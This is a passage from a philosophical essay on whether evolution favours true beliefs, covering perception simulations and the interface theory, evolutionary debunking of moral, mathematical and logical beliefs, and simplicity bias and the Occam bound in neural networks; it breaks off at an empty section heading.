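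A second set of simulations, with just two payoff functions, showed that the variety of a creature's goals matters more than their number. Hundreds of goals can seem necessary for a truthful encoding when payoff functions are drawn at random, because such functions are often much alike. When the two functions overlapped almost completely, 90 per cent of simulations produced a strict interface. When they overlapped by about half, 91 per cent produced a truthful encoding, and when they overlapped by only about a tenth, all of them did.

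Berke and colleagues conclude that people probably "perceive the world as it is". That goes well beyond the simulations, whose most successful agents couldn't tell one unit of water from five. The result also requires neighbouring amounts to have similar payoffs. If those payoffs varied erratically, knowing roughly how much water there was would be useless, and selection wouldn't favour any encoding. The result also wouldn't hold if a creature had more dimensions of perception than goals, because each dimension could then specialise in one goal.

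The most disputed assumption is that an agent's encoding stays the same when its goal changes. Without it, Robby could have a separate interface for each goal, seeing good and bad water when thirsty, and low and high water when filling a pool. Berke and colleagues argue that human vision doesn't work like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after you measure them. They admit that the general claim that perception doesn't change with goals remains controversial, and present their conclusion as conditional on it.

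Judging by how eyes work, however, I think their conclusion can be supported by a weaker assumption than this. If a creature switches between two interfaces but uses the same pair of eyes for both, those eyes must register every distinction that either interface uses, even if the creature is aware of only some of them at a time. It could avoid this only by having a separate sense organ for each goal.

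### The distinctions that selection preserves

Dalla Riva tries to prove in general what Berke and colleagues found by simulation. His paper is a single-author preprint, so it needs more caution than an established result, but its central theorem is short enough to check.

He imagines a creature that sees a percept and has to estimate some number that matters for its current task. An encoding's risk is its average squared error over all tasks, weighted by how often each comes up and how much it matters. Two states of the world can cause errors only if the encoding merges them. Let the task distance between states a and b, written d(a, b), be the average squared difference between the right answers for a and for b. Then the risk is the sum, over every pair of merged states, of

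p(a) × p(b) × d(a, b) ÷ P

where p(a) and p(b) are the probabilities of the two states, and P is the total probability of the percept they share.

In the pool example each level has a probability of 1/4 and each percept 1/2, so every merged pair has a weight of (1/4 × 1/4) ÷ 1/2 = 1/8. Suppose the second task is scored 5 for "add" and 0 for "remove", and the two tasks are equally common. Levels 1 and 2 differ by 5 on the first task and not at all on the second, so their task distance is (25 + 0)/2 = 12.5, as it is for levels 3 and 4. The low-or-high encoding merges only these two pairs, so its risk is 2 × 1/8 × 12.5, or about 3.1. The good-or-bad encoding has the same risk, because its pairs differ by 5 on the second task and not at all on the first. If the second task becomes three times as common as the first, the risk falls to about 1.6 for the low-or-high encoding and rises to about 4.7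 for the good-or-bad encoding, making the low-or-high encoding clearly better.

Dalla Riva says that the tasks separate two states if the task distance between them is more than zero. No term in the sum can be negative, so the risk is zero only if every term is zero. An encoding therefore has zero risk exactly when it merges only states that no task separates. He calls such an encoding ecologically veridical. Suppose some pools come from rain and others from a spring, and the difference doesn't affect anything the creature does. It can merge the two kinds without harm. If it later starts to cook with the water and the minerals in spring water spoil the food, merging them will then do harm. As long as a creature keeps its old tasks, new ones can add to the distinctions it needs but can't remove any.

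This explains both sets of simulations. With one task, good-or-bad percepts preserve everything that matters. With many different tasks, a creature can safely merge few states of the world, and if it has too few percepts to distinguish the rest, selection favours the grouping with the lowest risk. The result about which encodings are best doesn't depend on the process that finds them, so it may also apply to networks trained to predict the next word of a text.

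Dalla Riva summarises the theorem by saying that selection preserves "exactly those" distinctions that the task ecology requires, but the theorem shows only that the best encodings preserve at least those. An encoding that also separates rainwater from spring water has zero risk too, so selection doesn't favour removing the extra distinction unless it uses up a percept or some energy.

Evolution may also fail to reach the best encoding. Dalla Riva simulated populations of 500 agents with eleven states and eleven percepts, enough percepts to give each state its own. When the closest pair of states had a task distance of about 1, about 63 per cent of agents ended up separating all eleven states. When that distance was about 0.2, only 17 per cent did, and when it was smaller still, almost none did. Mutation kept merging nearly equivalent states, and these mergers did too little harm for selection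 to reverse them. The average risk was low in every case, so a population can perform well and still miss real differences. In nature, mutation may never produce the best encoding, because development rules out many changes.

A perceiver can also keep states apart without representing them correctly. Swapping the labels of two percepts doesn't change Dalla Riva's risk, so an encoding could label the four pool levels 3, 1, 4 and 2, losing their order, and still count as fully veridical. Berke and colleagues require percepts to preserve order, which is closer to what most people mean by seeing things as they are. Ecological veridicality makes true beliefs possible, but the mind still has to interpret its percepts correctly.

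### What a percept is about

In *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception* (2015), the philosopher Jonathan Cohen argued that Hoffman's case rests on misunderstandings about representation. Hoffman summarised Cohen's three objections in a response on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019). The first is that Hoffman's definition of truthful perception seems to require a percept to be identical to what it represents. The second is that his theory implies that we truthfully perceive fitness payoffs. The third is that nobody can call a percept true or false before saying what it is about.

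Hoffman answers the first objection easily, since he requires only a homomorphism. The other two are harder to answer. When Robby sees green, he is right whether green represents between 2 and 8 units of water or water that is good to drink. His percept would be false only if it represented an exact amount or a place in an order, and nothing in the simulation suggests that it does. Hoffman could reply that a payoff is not an objective feature of the world, because he defines fitness as depending on the organism, its state and its action as well as on the world. But whether a mushroom is poisonous also depends on who eats it, and it can still be true that a mushroom is poisonous to people.

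Edelman, a psychologist, accepts that percepts needn't resemble objects, but argues that they can be truthful about relations and that selection should favour this kind of truth. The pool example supports him. To decide whether to add water, the perceiver needs to know only whether the level is below the middle, whatever water is like in itself. Another commentator, Rainer Mausfeld, objected that notions such as truth play no role in explaining how perception works. He may be right about the explanation, since one can describe how the eye and brain turn light into percepts without asking whether the percepts are true, but we would still want to know whether to rely on them.

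In *Probing the interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015) replied to commentators and stood by their claim that selection favours untruthful perceptions tuned to fitness. They and their critics agree that fitness drives the evolution of the senses, but disagree over how often fitness depends on the structure of the world. The later work on multiple goals suggests that it does much more often than the early games implied.

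### Does the theory undermine its own evidence?

Biologists learned about evolution by looking at fossils, finches and beetles. If these are only icons, it's unclear why anyone should believe in evolution, the process that supposedly made them so. Hoffman and his co-authors touch on the problem in a footnote. They treat salt, water and food as objective "just for sake of example", and say that if human perception is a strict interface, all of these are symbols peculiar to our species. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The Interface Theory of Perception*, even the appearance that a tennis racquet makes a ball move is just one icon next to another. *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, a piece in the same series, argues that the theory contradicts itself.

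One could defend the argument as a reduction to absurdity. The abstract of the published paper, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), starts from the assumption that perception involves inferring states of the objective world, which Prakash and colleagues say in their draft that they reject. They can assume their opponents' beliefs for the sake of argument to show that these conflict, as Plantinga did, but that would show only that at least one of the beliefs is wrong. An opponent could give up the idea that organisms act on a single best guess and still hold that they see real water.

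Prakash and colleagues also assume "universal Darwinism", the view that selection works on anything that copies itself with variations. This lets them state the theory without mentioning beetles or DNA. It doesn't show that the world behind the icons contains anything that copies itself, or that payoffs there don't match its structure. Their evidence for the second point is mostly about salt and water. They also argue mathematically that a payoff function picked at random will almost never only rise or only fall. But payoffs in nature aren't picked at random, so the argument has the same weakness as Plantinga's assumption that a belief has a 1/2 chance of being true.

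We know that the male jewel beetle mistakes a bottle for a female only because we can see that it is a bottle. If our own perceptions were no guide to what is there, the example would not be evidence that anyone misperceives anything.

A more modest version of the theory doesn't have this problem. Our senses probably do fail to distinguish many states of the world whose differences never mattered to our ancestors. We can't discover these differences by looking harder, but we can sometimes discover them with instruments. In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel split sunlight with a prism and put a thermometer just beyond the red end of the spectrum, where he could see no light, and the temperature rose. The rising mercury let him detect infrared light, which his eyes couldn't distinguish from darkness.

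## Beliefs about morality, mathematics and logic

No instrument measures right and wrong, so we can't check our moral beliefs the way Herschel could check his eyes against a thermometer. In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours, though not necessarily the same conscience. He wrote that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

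These people would presumably feel as sure of their duties as we do of ours. Their certainty would come from what had been good for the hive. If our certainty has a similar origin, it isn't obvious that we have any better reason to trust it. Many philosophers now raise this doubt about one subject at a time, rather than about all beliefs at once as Plantinga did.

### The form of the argument

Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, take the general form of the argument from the philosopher Guy Kahane:

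1. A certain process explains why someone holds a belief.
2. That process is "off-track", meaning that it produces beliefs in a way that is insensitive to their truth.
3. So the belief is unjustified.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Like Darwin's doubt, it gives us reason to distrust a belief's source without showing that the belief is false. In *Debunking Arguments*, Clarke-Doane imagines a man who tells us about a new species of bird. If we learn that he is a pathological liar, we should stop believing that the species exists, although it may.

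The usual test for the second premise is whether a belief's truth is part of the best explanation of why it evolved. Beliefs about tigers pass, because believing that a tiger was close helped our ancestors only when one was.

### Street's dilemma

Moral beliefs seem to fail the test. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, begins with judgements that people make nearly everywhere, such as that we have reason to stay alive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should repay those who help us. She thinks natural selection indirectly explains much of this pattern. Long before our ancestors could express moral judgements in words, they inherited tendencies to feel that certain things called for certain responses, as a bird may feel a pull towards feeding its chicks. These tendencies then influenced the judgements that people reach by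 thinking and talking. If we had evolved like lions, men might feel that they sometimes had reason to kill another male's offspring.

Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or right independently of anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes we would have after reflection. In her view, realists must say whether natural selection had anything to do with these independent truths, and either answer raises problems for realism.

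If evolution's influence on our moral beliefs had nothing to do with moral truths, those beliefs could be true only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.

A realist may reply that reflection corrects the distortions that selection introduced into our values. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick made a similar point about Darwin's bees in 1872, when he said that a superior bee would surely aspire to "a milder solution" of the population problem. Darwin answered that many human societies had dealt with the problem by killing baby girls, which is not much milder. Street answers more generally that we can only test a value against our other values, so if selection distorted the whole set, we are testing distorted values against other distorted values. A bee who wondered whether to spare her brothers would have to consult her other values,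 and the good of the hive would probably come first among them.

Astronomers also check observations against other observations, but they can correct their mistakes because the planets affect what they see. New observations can therefore contradict a mistaken theory. Many realists think that moral facts don't cause anything. If so, it is hard to see how those facts could lead us to correct our moral beliefs.

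Now suppose the realist says that selection did track moral truth, because ancestors who grasped it did better. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival, the "adaptive link" account. On the rival account, the judgement that we should repay help spread because it made people repay help, much as a reflex makes a hand withdraw from a hot surface. People who repaid help received more of it. Street thinks the adaptive link account is better for three reasons:

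- It needs no independent moral truths.
- It is clearer. A predator can eat you if you fail to notice it, but nobody has explained how failing to notice a moral truth of the realist's kind could kill you.
- It explains more. People tend to favour their own group over outsiders, which many of us now think is wrong. The adaptive link account can explain this tendency, but a realist can hardly say that it evolved because it was correct.

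This is a strong argument against realists who think moral facts cause nothing. It has less force against those who identify moral facts with natural ones, as chemists identify water with H₂O. If being good for someone is the same thing as, for example, contributing to a long life, our ancestors could have tracked it as they tracked cliffs and fires. Street replies that the realist must still explain how we know that goodness is this and not something else, and that the judgements we would use to decide have the same evolutionary history. The matter isn't settled, since Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account all fail.

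The philosopher Richard Joyce applied the same test in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) but drew a different conclusion. He argues that an evolutionary explanation of our moral beliefs does not presuppose that they are true, so those beliefs may be unjustified. Street, by contrast, wants us to keep most of our moral beliefs and give up realism. Clarke-Doane objects that debunking doesn't usually give us a reason to give up realism. When we learn that the man who told us about the bird is a liar, we give up our belief in the bird, but we don't start to think that facts about birds depend on our opinions.

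Street's choice is more reasonable than this comparison suggests. Our only evidence for the bird was what the liar told us, whereas most people are surer that torture is wrong than they are of any theory about what makes it wrong. If moral truth ultimately depends on our own attitudes, we should also expect our moral beliefs to fit it. But on that view the hive people could be right to think that they ought to kill their brothers, which many will find hard to accept.

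### A third factor

Two clocks can agree although neither affects the other, because the same radio signal sets both. Some realists think our moral beliefs agree with the moral truth in a similar way. The philosopher David Enoch's version runs roughly as follows:

1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection led our ancestors to value what helped them to survive.
3. What helps us to survive is, other things being equal, good, because survival is.
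4. So the things that selection led us to value tend to be good.

The goodness of survival is the "third factor" that connects our moral beliefs with the truth, so our being right is no coincidence, even though selection never had to detect goodness. Erik Wielenberg, another realist, gives a similar account of rights. If any creature with certain mental abilities has rights, and nobody can believe they have rights without those abilities, then everyone who believes they have rights is correct, however the belief arose.

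Critics object that these replies assume what is in question, since selection might have misled us about whether survival is good or whether mental abilities confer rights. The realist can answer that every explanation of a faculty's reliability takes some beliefs for granted. For example, we explain why eyesight is reliable by citing facts about tigers and trees, which we know largely through eyesight.

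That is partly fair, but the two cases differ. When we assume that our eyes are roughly reliable and investigate them, we find blind spots and illusions, and we might have found much worse faults. Enoch's reasoning, by contrast, would reassure almost anyone. A philosopher among the hive people could start from the premise that the hive's survival is good, note that killing brothers helps the hive survive, and conclude that evolution had given her people a reliable conscience.

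The reasoning may also justify too much. Favouring one's own group probably helped our ancestors to survive, so by the third step it is good, other things being equal. The realist can reply that other values, such as fairness to strangers, outweigh it, but the goodness of survival doesn't explain how we came to be right about those values.

### One lion plus one lion

Joyce accepts that his argument would be in serious trouble if it also showed that we aren't justified in believing that 1 + 1 = 2. He thinks arithmetic is safe because we can't explain how it helps a creature to believe that 1 + 1 = 2 without assuming that the belief is true. In one example, two creatures are behind some bushes, with one lion to the left and one to the right. The creature that believes that 1 + 1 = 0 walks out and gets eaten, while the one that believes that 1 + 1 = 2 stays where it is.

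Clarke-Doane answers that "1 + 1 = 2" is about numbers, and numbers were not what threatened the creatures. What mattered was a fact about lions. If there is exactly one lion to the left and exactly one to the right, and no lion is in both places, then there are exactly two lions to the left or right. This seems to mention numbers too, but logicians can state it without them. "There is exactly one lion to the left" becomes

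∃x (Lx ∧ ∀y (Ly → y = x))

where Lx means that x is a lion to the left. In words, some lion is to the left, and any lion to the left is that same lion. "There are exactly two" becomes the claim that there is a lion x and a different lion y, and that any lion there is either x or y. The fact about lions is then a truth of logic, which holds whether or not numbers exist. It explains why the first creature survived, so the explanation doesn't need the truth of arithmetic.

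Braddock, Mogensen and Sinnott-Armstrong object that a truth about lions can't explain why believing that 1 + 1 = 2 is useful in general, since the belief also helps with cliffs and berries. Clarke-Doane considers replacing the truth about lions with a single statement about all properties, but this requires a stronger logic, and many philosophers think our knowledge of that logic is as puzzling as our knowledge of arithmetic. He also suggests using a pattern with blanks, which yields one truth for lions, another for cliffs and so on. That seems to be enough, because each time the belief helped an ancestor, it helped with a particular kind of thing.

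Even if Joyce were right that the explanation needs arithmetic, that would not settle the matter. In *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, Clarke-Doane distinguishes justifying our beliefs about a subject from explaining why they are reliable. If a well-tested theory of evolution implied that 1 + 1 = 2, we would have evidence for the sum, but we would still not know why our mathematical beliefs in general tend to match the mathematical facts.

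Clarke-Doane (2012), in *Morality and Mathematics*, concludes that anyone who rejects moral realism because of evolution is under pressure to reject realism about mathematics too. That seems correct if realism about mathematics means that numbers exist independently of us. But selection still gives us some reason to trust arithmetic as a way of counting things, because a species that miscounted lions would suffer for it. It gives no comparable support to any one moral code, since different codes suit species that live differently. People who had evolved to live like hive bees, for example, would disagree with us about whether it is wrong to kill their brothers, though they would still have to count lions as we do.

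This support extends to little of mathematics, because no ancestor's survival depended on the properties of infinite sets. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, combines realism with the view that there is a single system of whole numbers but many variations on other mathematical structures. If he is right, true beliefs about those other structures may be easier to have than they seem, because a consistent theory that fails to describe one variation may correctly describe another.

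### Whether selection could explain our logic

Clarke-Doane's treatment of the lions relies on logic, which raises the question of how we came to be right about it. Schechter, in *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?*, points out that the logical claims people accept on reflection are mostly true, such as the claim that every walrus is a walrus. This reliability is surprising because logical truths, unlike the facts Arthur Conan Doyle made up about Sherlock Holmes, don't seem to depend on us, and we don't see or hear them either.

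The test that raised a problem for moral beliefs can't show whether our logical beliefs are reliable, because every true logical belief passes it. Clarke-Doane notes that every explanation implies every logical truth. Even if someone chose her logical beliefs by tossing a coin, an explanation of how the coin fell would imply all the true ones. An explanation of reliability has to show that the truth of the beliefs made a difference to whether we came to hold them.

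Schechter argues that we are right about logical truths because we are good at deductive reasoning. He thinks it is easy to explain how this reasoning works reliably, because we follow rules, such as inferring A from "A and B", that can never lead from a truth to a falsehood. He treats how we came to have reliable rules as a separate question, and answers it by appealing to natural selection. An ancestor who knew that a predator was in one of two groves, and then learned that it wasn't in the first, would benefit from concluding that it was in the second.

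He insists that selection must explain why our rules are reliable, not just why we have these particular ones. If a girl picks the number 17 because it is her house number, we know why she picked 17, and 17 is necessarily prime. But we haven't explained why she picked a prime, which looks like an accident. Similarly, the reliability of our rules would look like an accident unless our ancestors benefited from that reliability.

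Schechter lists four difficulties for any such account:

- Deduction gives us no new information about the world, so it is hard to see what advantage it could bring.
- Selection seems able to explain why we have useful rules, but not why we have highly reliable ones.
- Ancestors reasoned about food and danger, whereas our logic works for complicated claims about any subject.
- The rules we use could not possibly lead from truth to falsehood, whereas selection could at best favour rules that did not in fact do so.

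The example of the groves partly answers the first two. An ancestor can know both facts about the predator and still fail to put them together, and a rule that sent her into the wrong grove would be harmful because it was unreliable. As for the third, a rule like this depends only on the form of the claims, so it works equally well for claims about galaxies. One general rule may well be simpler for a brain to implement than a separate rule for each subject.

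The fourth difficulty is harder to answer. A rule of logic that failed only in circumstances our ancestors never met, like the idea that things move only while something pushes them, would have served them as well as a correct one. But people reason about nearly everything they do, so a faulty rule of logic would have had many more chances to cause harm than a faulty idea about how things move on frozen lakes.

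People make mistakes in deduction, sometimes systematically. Schechter treats most of these as slips in applying reliable rules. He concludes only that nothing in principle prevents evolution from explaining our reliability about logic, not that evolution must explain it. Seitz doubts that early humans needed the standard rules of deduction, and suggests that these rules are cultural products, perhaps only a few thousand years old. That is plausible for the rules in a logic textbook, but the inference about the groves seems too simple and too useful to have appeared so late.

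### The Milvian bridge

Wilkins and Griffiths call any argument that links true belief to practical success a "Milvian bridge", after the battle of the Milvian Bridge in 312. According to tradition, Constantine won because his Christian beliefs were true and his opponents' pagan beliefs were false. An evolutionary Milvian bridge has to connect the facts about a subject with the reproductive success of creatures who have beliefs about it. The connection must make it reasonable to accept and act on the beliefs that our evolved faculties produce, but those beliefs don't all have to be true.

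Wilkins and Griffiths think selection does favour true beliefs about everyday matters, and that people miss this because they treat truth and fitness as competing explanations. They compare this to frogs that signal by waving a leg instead of calling. Selection might have favoured this signal because it is silent and so doesn't attract predators, or because other frogs can notice it beside a noisy stream. The evidence favours the second explanation. It makes no sense to ask whether selection favoured the signal for working beside streams or for increasing fitness, since the first is how it does the second. Likewise, they say, beliefs increase fitness by being true. A partial exception is a mind that, like an oversensitive smoke alarm, gives false alarms to avoid missing real dangers, but even that alarm has to respond to smoke.

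They find no such bridge for religion. The truth of religious beliefs plays no part in any of the leading evolutionary explanations of them, and no serious theologian compares religions by how many children their followers raise. In a post on Evolving Thoughts, Wilkins adds that people who reject the local god may lose business, jobs or even their lives, so it is useful to agree with the neighbours whatever they believe. He concludes that we should distrust beliefs about gods "in the absence of any other source of reliable information". That qualification is important because any argument or evidence for God's existence would have to be judged on its merits.

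Wilkins and Griffiths find no link between the truth of moral beliefs and their evolutionary success, but they think moral beliefs may not need one. If moral truth doesn't consist in matching facts outside us, moral beliefs can be true even if selection didn't track such facts. They think this defence is much less plausible for religion, because most believers take God's existence to be a fact that doesn't depend on them.

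Selection didn't favour our ancestors for doing calculus or understanding quantum mechanics, so evolution gives us no direct reason to trust scientific beliefs. Wilkins and Griffiths propose an indirect one. We have grounds to trust everyday perception and reasoning, and we use them to judge the data and arguments that scientists offer for their theories and methods. We can also use these faculties to discover their own limits, as psychologists do when they study visual illusions.

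Vlerick and Broadbent accept that this kind of reply defeats the sceptic who says evolution makes all our beliefs untrustworthy, but they point out that it achieves less than people often suppose. Even if some of our faculties are reliable, it doesn't follow that any particular one is. We also can't simply extend our trust in everyday beliefs to science, because the two often conflict. In folk biology, for example, people sort living things by hidden essences that they assume all members of a kind share. This assumption helps them guess whether an unfamiliar plant is edible, but evolutionary theory contradicts it.

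Vlerick and Broadbent propose assessing our faculties one subject at a time, using checks that a bad method could fail. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse will find out if she is wrong. It is hard to think of a similar check for the belief that survival is good.

### What debunking can show

The lack of such a check still doesn't show that our moral beliefs are mistaken. The philosopher Katia Vavova distinguishes two things the debunker might be trying to show. The first is that we have no independent reason to trust our moral judgement. But the same is true of our perception and reasoning as a whole, so this argument would lead to doubt about everything. The second is that we have positive reason to think our moral beliefs are wrong. To show this, the debunker needs some idea of what the moral truth is like, just as someone needs some idea of where Bermuda is to tell that the wind is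 blowing a boat away from it. But a debunker who has put every moral belief under suspicion can't use any of them to find out what the moral truth is like.

Street would answer that there are so many possible sets of values that we would be extremely unlikely to hit the true one by accident. This argument has some force, but it seems to treat every possible morality as equally likely to be true, including one on which we should scream at purple things. Plantinga made a similar assumption when he gave each belief a 1/2 chance of being true.

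Vavova's objection still allows more limited debunking, in which we criticise some moral beliefs by relying on others. Someone who already thinks that strangers matter as much as neighbours can use the evolutionary explanation of group loyalty to discount her feeling that strangers matter less.

The philosopher Roger White doubts that learning what caused a belief has much special power to undermine it. Taken literally, the requirement that a fact help explain our belief in it would also rule out some good beliefs. Tomorrow's sunrise doesn't explain why we expect it, because it hasn't happened yet. We expect it because of past sunrises, and the earth's rotation explains both those and the next one. The rotation is also a third factor, but astronomers can study it without first assuming that the sun will rise tomorrow. Enoch has no such independent way to establish that survival is good.

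It is also hard to test moral beliefs by asking whether they would have been different if the moral facts had been. The philosopher Michael Ruse imagined two worlds that differ only in that one has an objective morality, and said people would think and act the same in both. But realists usually hold that the most basic moral truths could not have been different, just as 1 + 1 could not have been 3. It is unclear what we would have believed in an impossible situation, and if the question makes sense, we would probably have held the same arithmetical beliefs even if arithmetic had been different. Clarke-Doane argues that we can't dismiss moral beliefs on this ground unless we are willing to doubt all such necessary truths.

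Clarke-Doane suggests asking instead whether we could easily have had false moral beliefs. A strong evolutionary explanation may even help the realist here. If selection made our basic moral beliefs almost inevitable, we could not easily have had different ones. If those beliefs are also true, and could not have been false, then we could not easily have been wrong. He leaves open whether evolution might undermine moral beliefs in some other way.

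On this approach, the hive people are less worrying than they first appear, because our ancestors would have had to evolve very differently to live like bees. Disagreement among humans is more worrying, because people with our biology have thought slavery permissible, and most of us would probably have agreed if we had grown up where they did.

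## Why trained networks generalise: experiments with Boolean functions

We can't easily measure how often evolved minds are right about morality, because nobody has a list of correct answers to check them against. With an artificial network, an experimenter can choose the correct answers first, train the network on some of them, and count its mistakes on the rest. Boolean functions, which are rules that turn a string of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1, suit this kind of test well.

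### Two rules that fit the same seven facts

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine guessing whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from its temperature, colour and smell. Each feature has two possible values, so there are 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose you have tried seven kinds and disliked them all. Exactly two of the 256 rules fit your experience. They differ only on whether the eighth kind is tasty, and the seven bowls you have tried don't favour either rule.

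In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert published a general version of this result, one of the no-free-lunch theorems. Averaged over all possible rules, any learning method for yes-or-no questions has an error of 1/2 on unseen cases, the same as guessing. Engineers often choose the method that does best on data they have held back, but on Wolpert's average, choosing the one that does worst would work equally well.

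The average treats every rule as equally likely, so the label of each untried bowl is a separate coin toss, and you can't learn anything about it from the bowls you have tried. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote critics who call this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Wolpert replied that people who use a learning method have to show that it suits the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald rightly answer that Wolpert has to justify his own assumption too, and that he hasn't done so.

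A weaker claim holds without any averaging. Every method that draws conclusions from data alone fails in some situation where another method succeeds. Every such method therefore needs an inductive bias, and its success depends on whether that bias suits the subject. Wolpert's later paper *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) makes a similar point, that a method generalises well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the real world.

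### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for bias in networks before any training. They used Boolean functions of seven bits. Seven bits allow 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions. Their network had two hidden layers of 40 units and could compute almost all of them. They set its parameters at random, noted which function it computed, and repeated this up to ten billion times.

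Some functions appeared repeatedly. If every function had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The frequencies fitted a simple curve, and if that curve holds for all the functions, the most common is about 10³⁹ times as probable as the rarest.

The common functions were simple. To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote out each function's 128 answers in a row and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is related to the methods that compress computer files. It counts roughly how many new patterns appear along the row, so a row of zeros scores low and a row of coin tosses scores high. The measure stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would print the row, because no general procedure can calculate that length. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

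An analogy with computer programs helps to explain the bias. Suppose a computer reads a long row of random bits as a program and ignores whatever comes after the program ends. Any particular 10-bit program will then turn up about once in 1,000 tries, and any particular 50-bit program about once in 10¹⁵. In a network, similarly, a great many settings of the parameters produce the same simple function, while a complex function needs many parameters to have just the right values. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew on a mathematical result of this kind, which limits a function's probability to

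2^(−aK + b)

where K is its complexity, and a and b are constants for the type of network. The same formula describes how often random RNA sequences fold into different structures. Natural selection may therefore also choose from a pool in which simple forms are common.

### Turning the bias down

A network that favours simple functions might still generalise well for some other reason. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this by varying the strength of the preference for simplicity. They used a type of unit called tanh, for which a wider spread of initial random weights weakens the preference, and compared a spread of 1 with a spread of 8. Their networks had ten layers of 40 units, with more than 10,000 parameters.

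Each network learned 64 of a function's 128 answers perfectly and then predicted the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. Mingard and colleagues repeated the training from 1,000 random starting points for each function they studied in detail. Networks with a stronger bias towards simple functions made far fewer mistakes than those with a weaker bias when the function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A third learner, which picked at random from all the functions that fit the training set, never did better than chance.

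Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one. It failed because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each extra bit also halves a function's probability, the two effects cancel, and the network is about as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one. But if each extra bit divides the probability by only 1.9, functions that are 100 bits more complex are together about 170 times as likely. The networks with the weaker bias usually learned functions more complex than the right one, and those with the stronger bias usually learned simpler ones.

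Mingard and colleagues could predict, without training anything, roughly how complex the learned functions would be. They took the probability that a random network computes a function of each complexity, then used Bayes' rule to adjust it for how well such functions fit the data. This suggests that the bias comes mainly from the network's design, not from gradient-based training. Networks that learned to classify photographs and handwritten digits also did worse as the spread of initial weights grew. Those networks were too large for the same calculation, so the evidence for them is less direct. Training may add to the bias. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small, which engineers often do, strongly favours simple functions.

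A bias towards simple functions suits some tasks better than others. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, found that the usual bias is close to ideal for classifying images, but that networks did better on several other tasks with units designed to favour more complex functions. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have a bias towards simplicity so extreme that researchers can construct noisy data sets on which these networks fail.

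The rules that are simple for a network may also differ from those that are simple for us, as Peirce's view of simplicity would suggest. The rule "answer 1 if an odd number of these five bits are 1s" fits in a sentence, but knowing four of the bits doesn't help predict the answer. Such rules are hard for a network to learn by small improvements, because getting part of the rule right doesn't reduce its error.

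### Why a short rule that fits is probably nearly right

If a rule is wrong in a fraction ε of cases, the chance that it gets all m randomly chosen cases right is (1 − ε)^m, which is never more than e^(−εm) (class notes, *Introduction to Machine Learning*, 2009). A rule that is wrong 1 per cent of the time has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of making no mistakes in 1,000 cases.

However, a learner that considers enough bad rules will find one that fits by luck, as Peirce did with the ages of his five poets. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a way to allow for this:

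1. Write every rule as a string of bits, in a code where no rule's string is the beginning of another's. If a rule takes K bits, give it the number 2^(−K). For any such code, these numbers add up to at most 1.
2. Choose δ, the total risk of being misled that you are willing to accept, and give each rule a share of it equal to δ × 2^(−K). The shares add up to at most δ.
3. For each rule, find the error at which its chance of fitting by luck is no more than its share. This means setting e^(−εm) equal to δ × 2^(−K).

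Solving for ε gives the Occam bound:

ε = (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ m

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all m cases has an error no greater than this bound. If m is 10,000 and δ is 0.01, the limit for a 100-bit rule is (69.3 + 4.6)/10,000, or about 0.7 per cent. For a 5,000-bit rule, it is about 35 per cent. A table that lists the 10,000 answers needs at least 10,000 bits, so its limit is at least about 69 per cent, and the bound doesn't guarantee that the table will do better than guessing.

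Mingard and colleagues saw this pattern when they set a limit on the complexity of the functions a learner could choose. Once the limit exceeded the complexity of the right function, the unbiased learner's error rose in a straight line, as the bound suggests. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed, because it rarely chose complex functions even when the limit allowed them.

The bound does not assume that nature is simple. Short rules deserve more trust because there are few of them, so a bad one is unlikely to fit thousands of cases by chance. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) states that the learner's bias need not be related to the situations that occur in nature. The bound holds for any code that the learner fixes before seeing the data.

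The bound is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. It holds even in Wolpert's random universe, but there the chance that even one 100-bit rule fits 10,000 different cases is at most 1 in 2⁹⁹⁰⁰. Finding a short rule that fits is therefore evidence that our world isn't random in this way.

The bound assumes that new cases come from the training distribution, and it limits only the average error over that distribution. A rule with an error below 0.7 per cent could still be wrong about every case of a kind that makes up 0.5 per cent of the distribution. If half of later cases were of that kind, the rule would be wrong at least half the time.

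### The argument from training history

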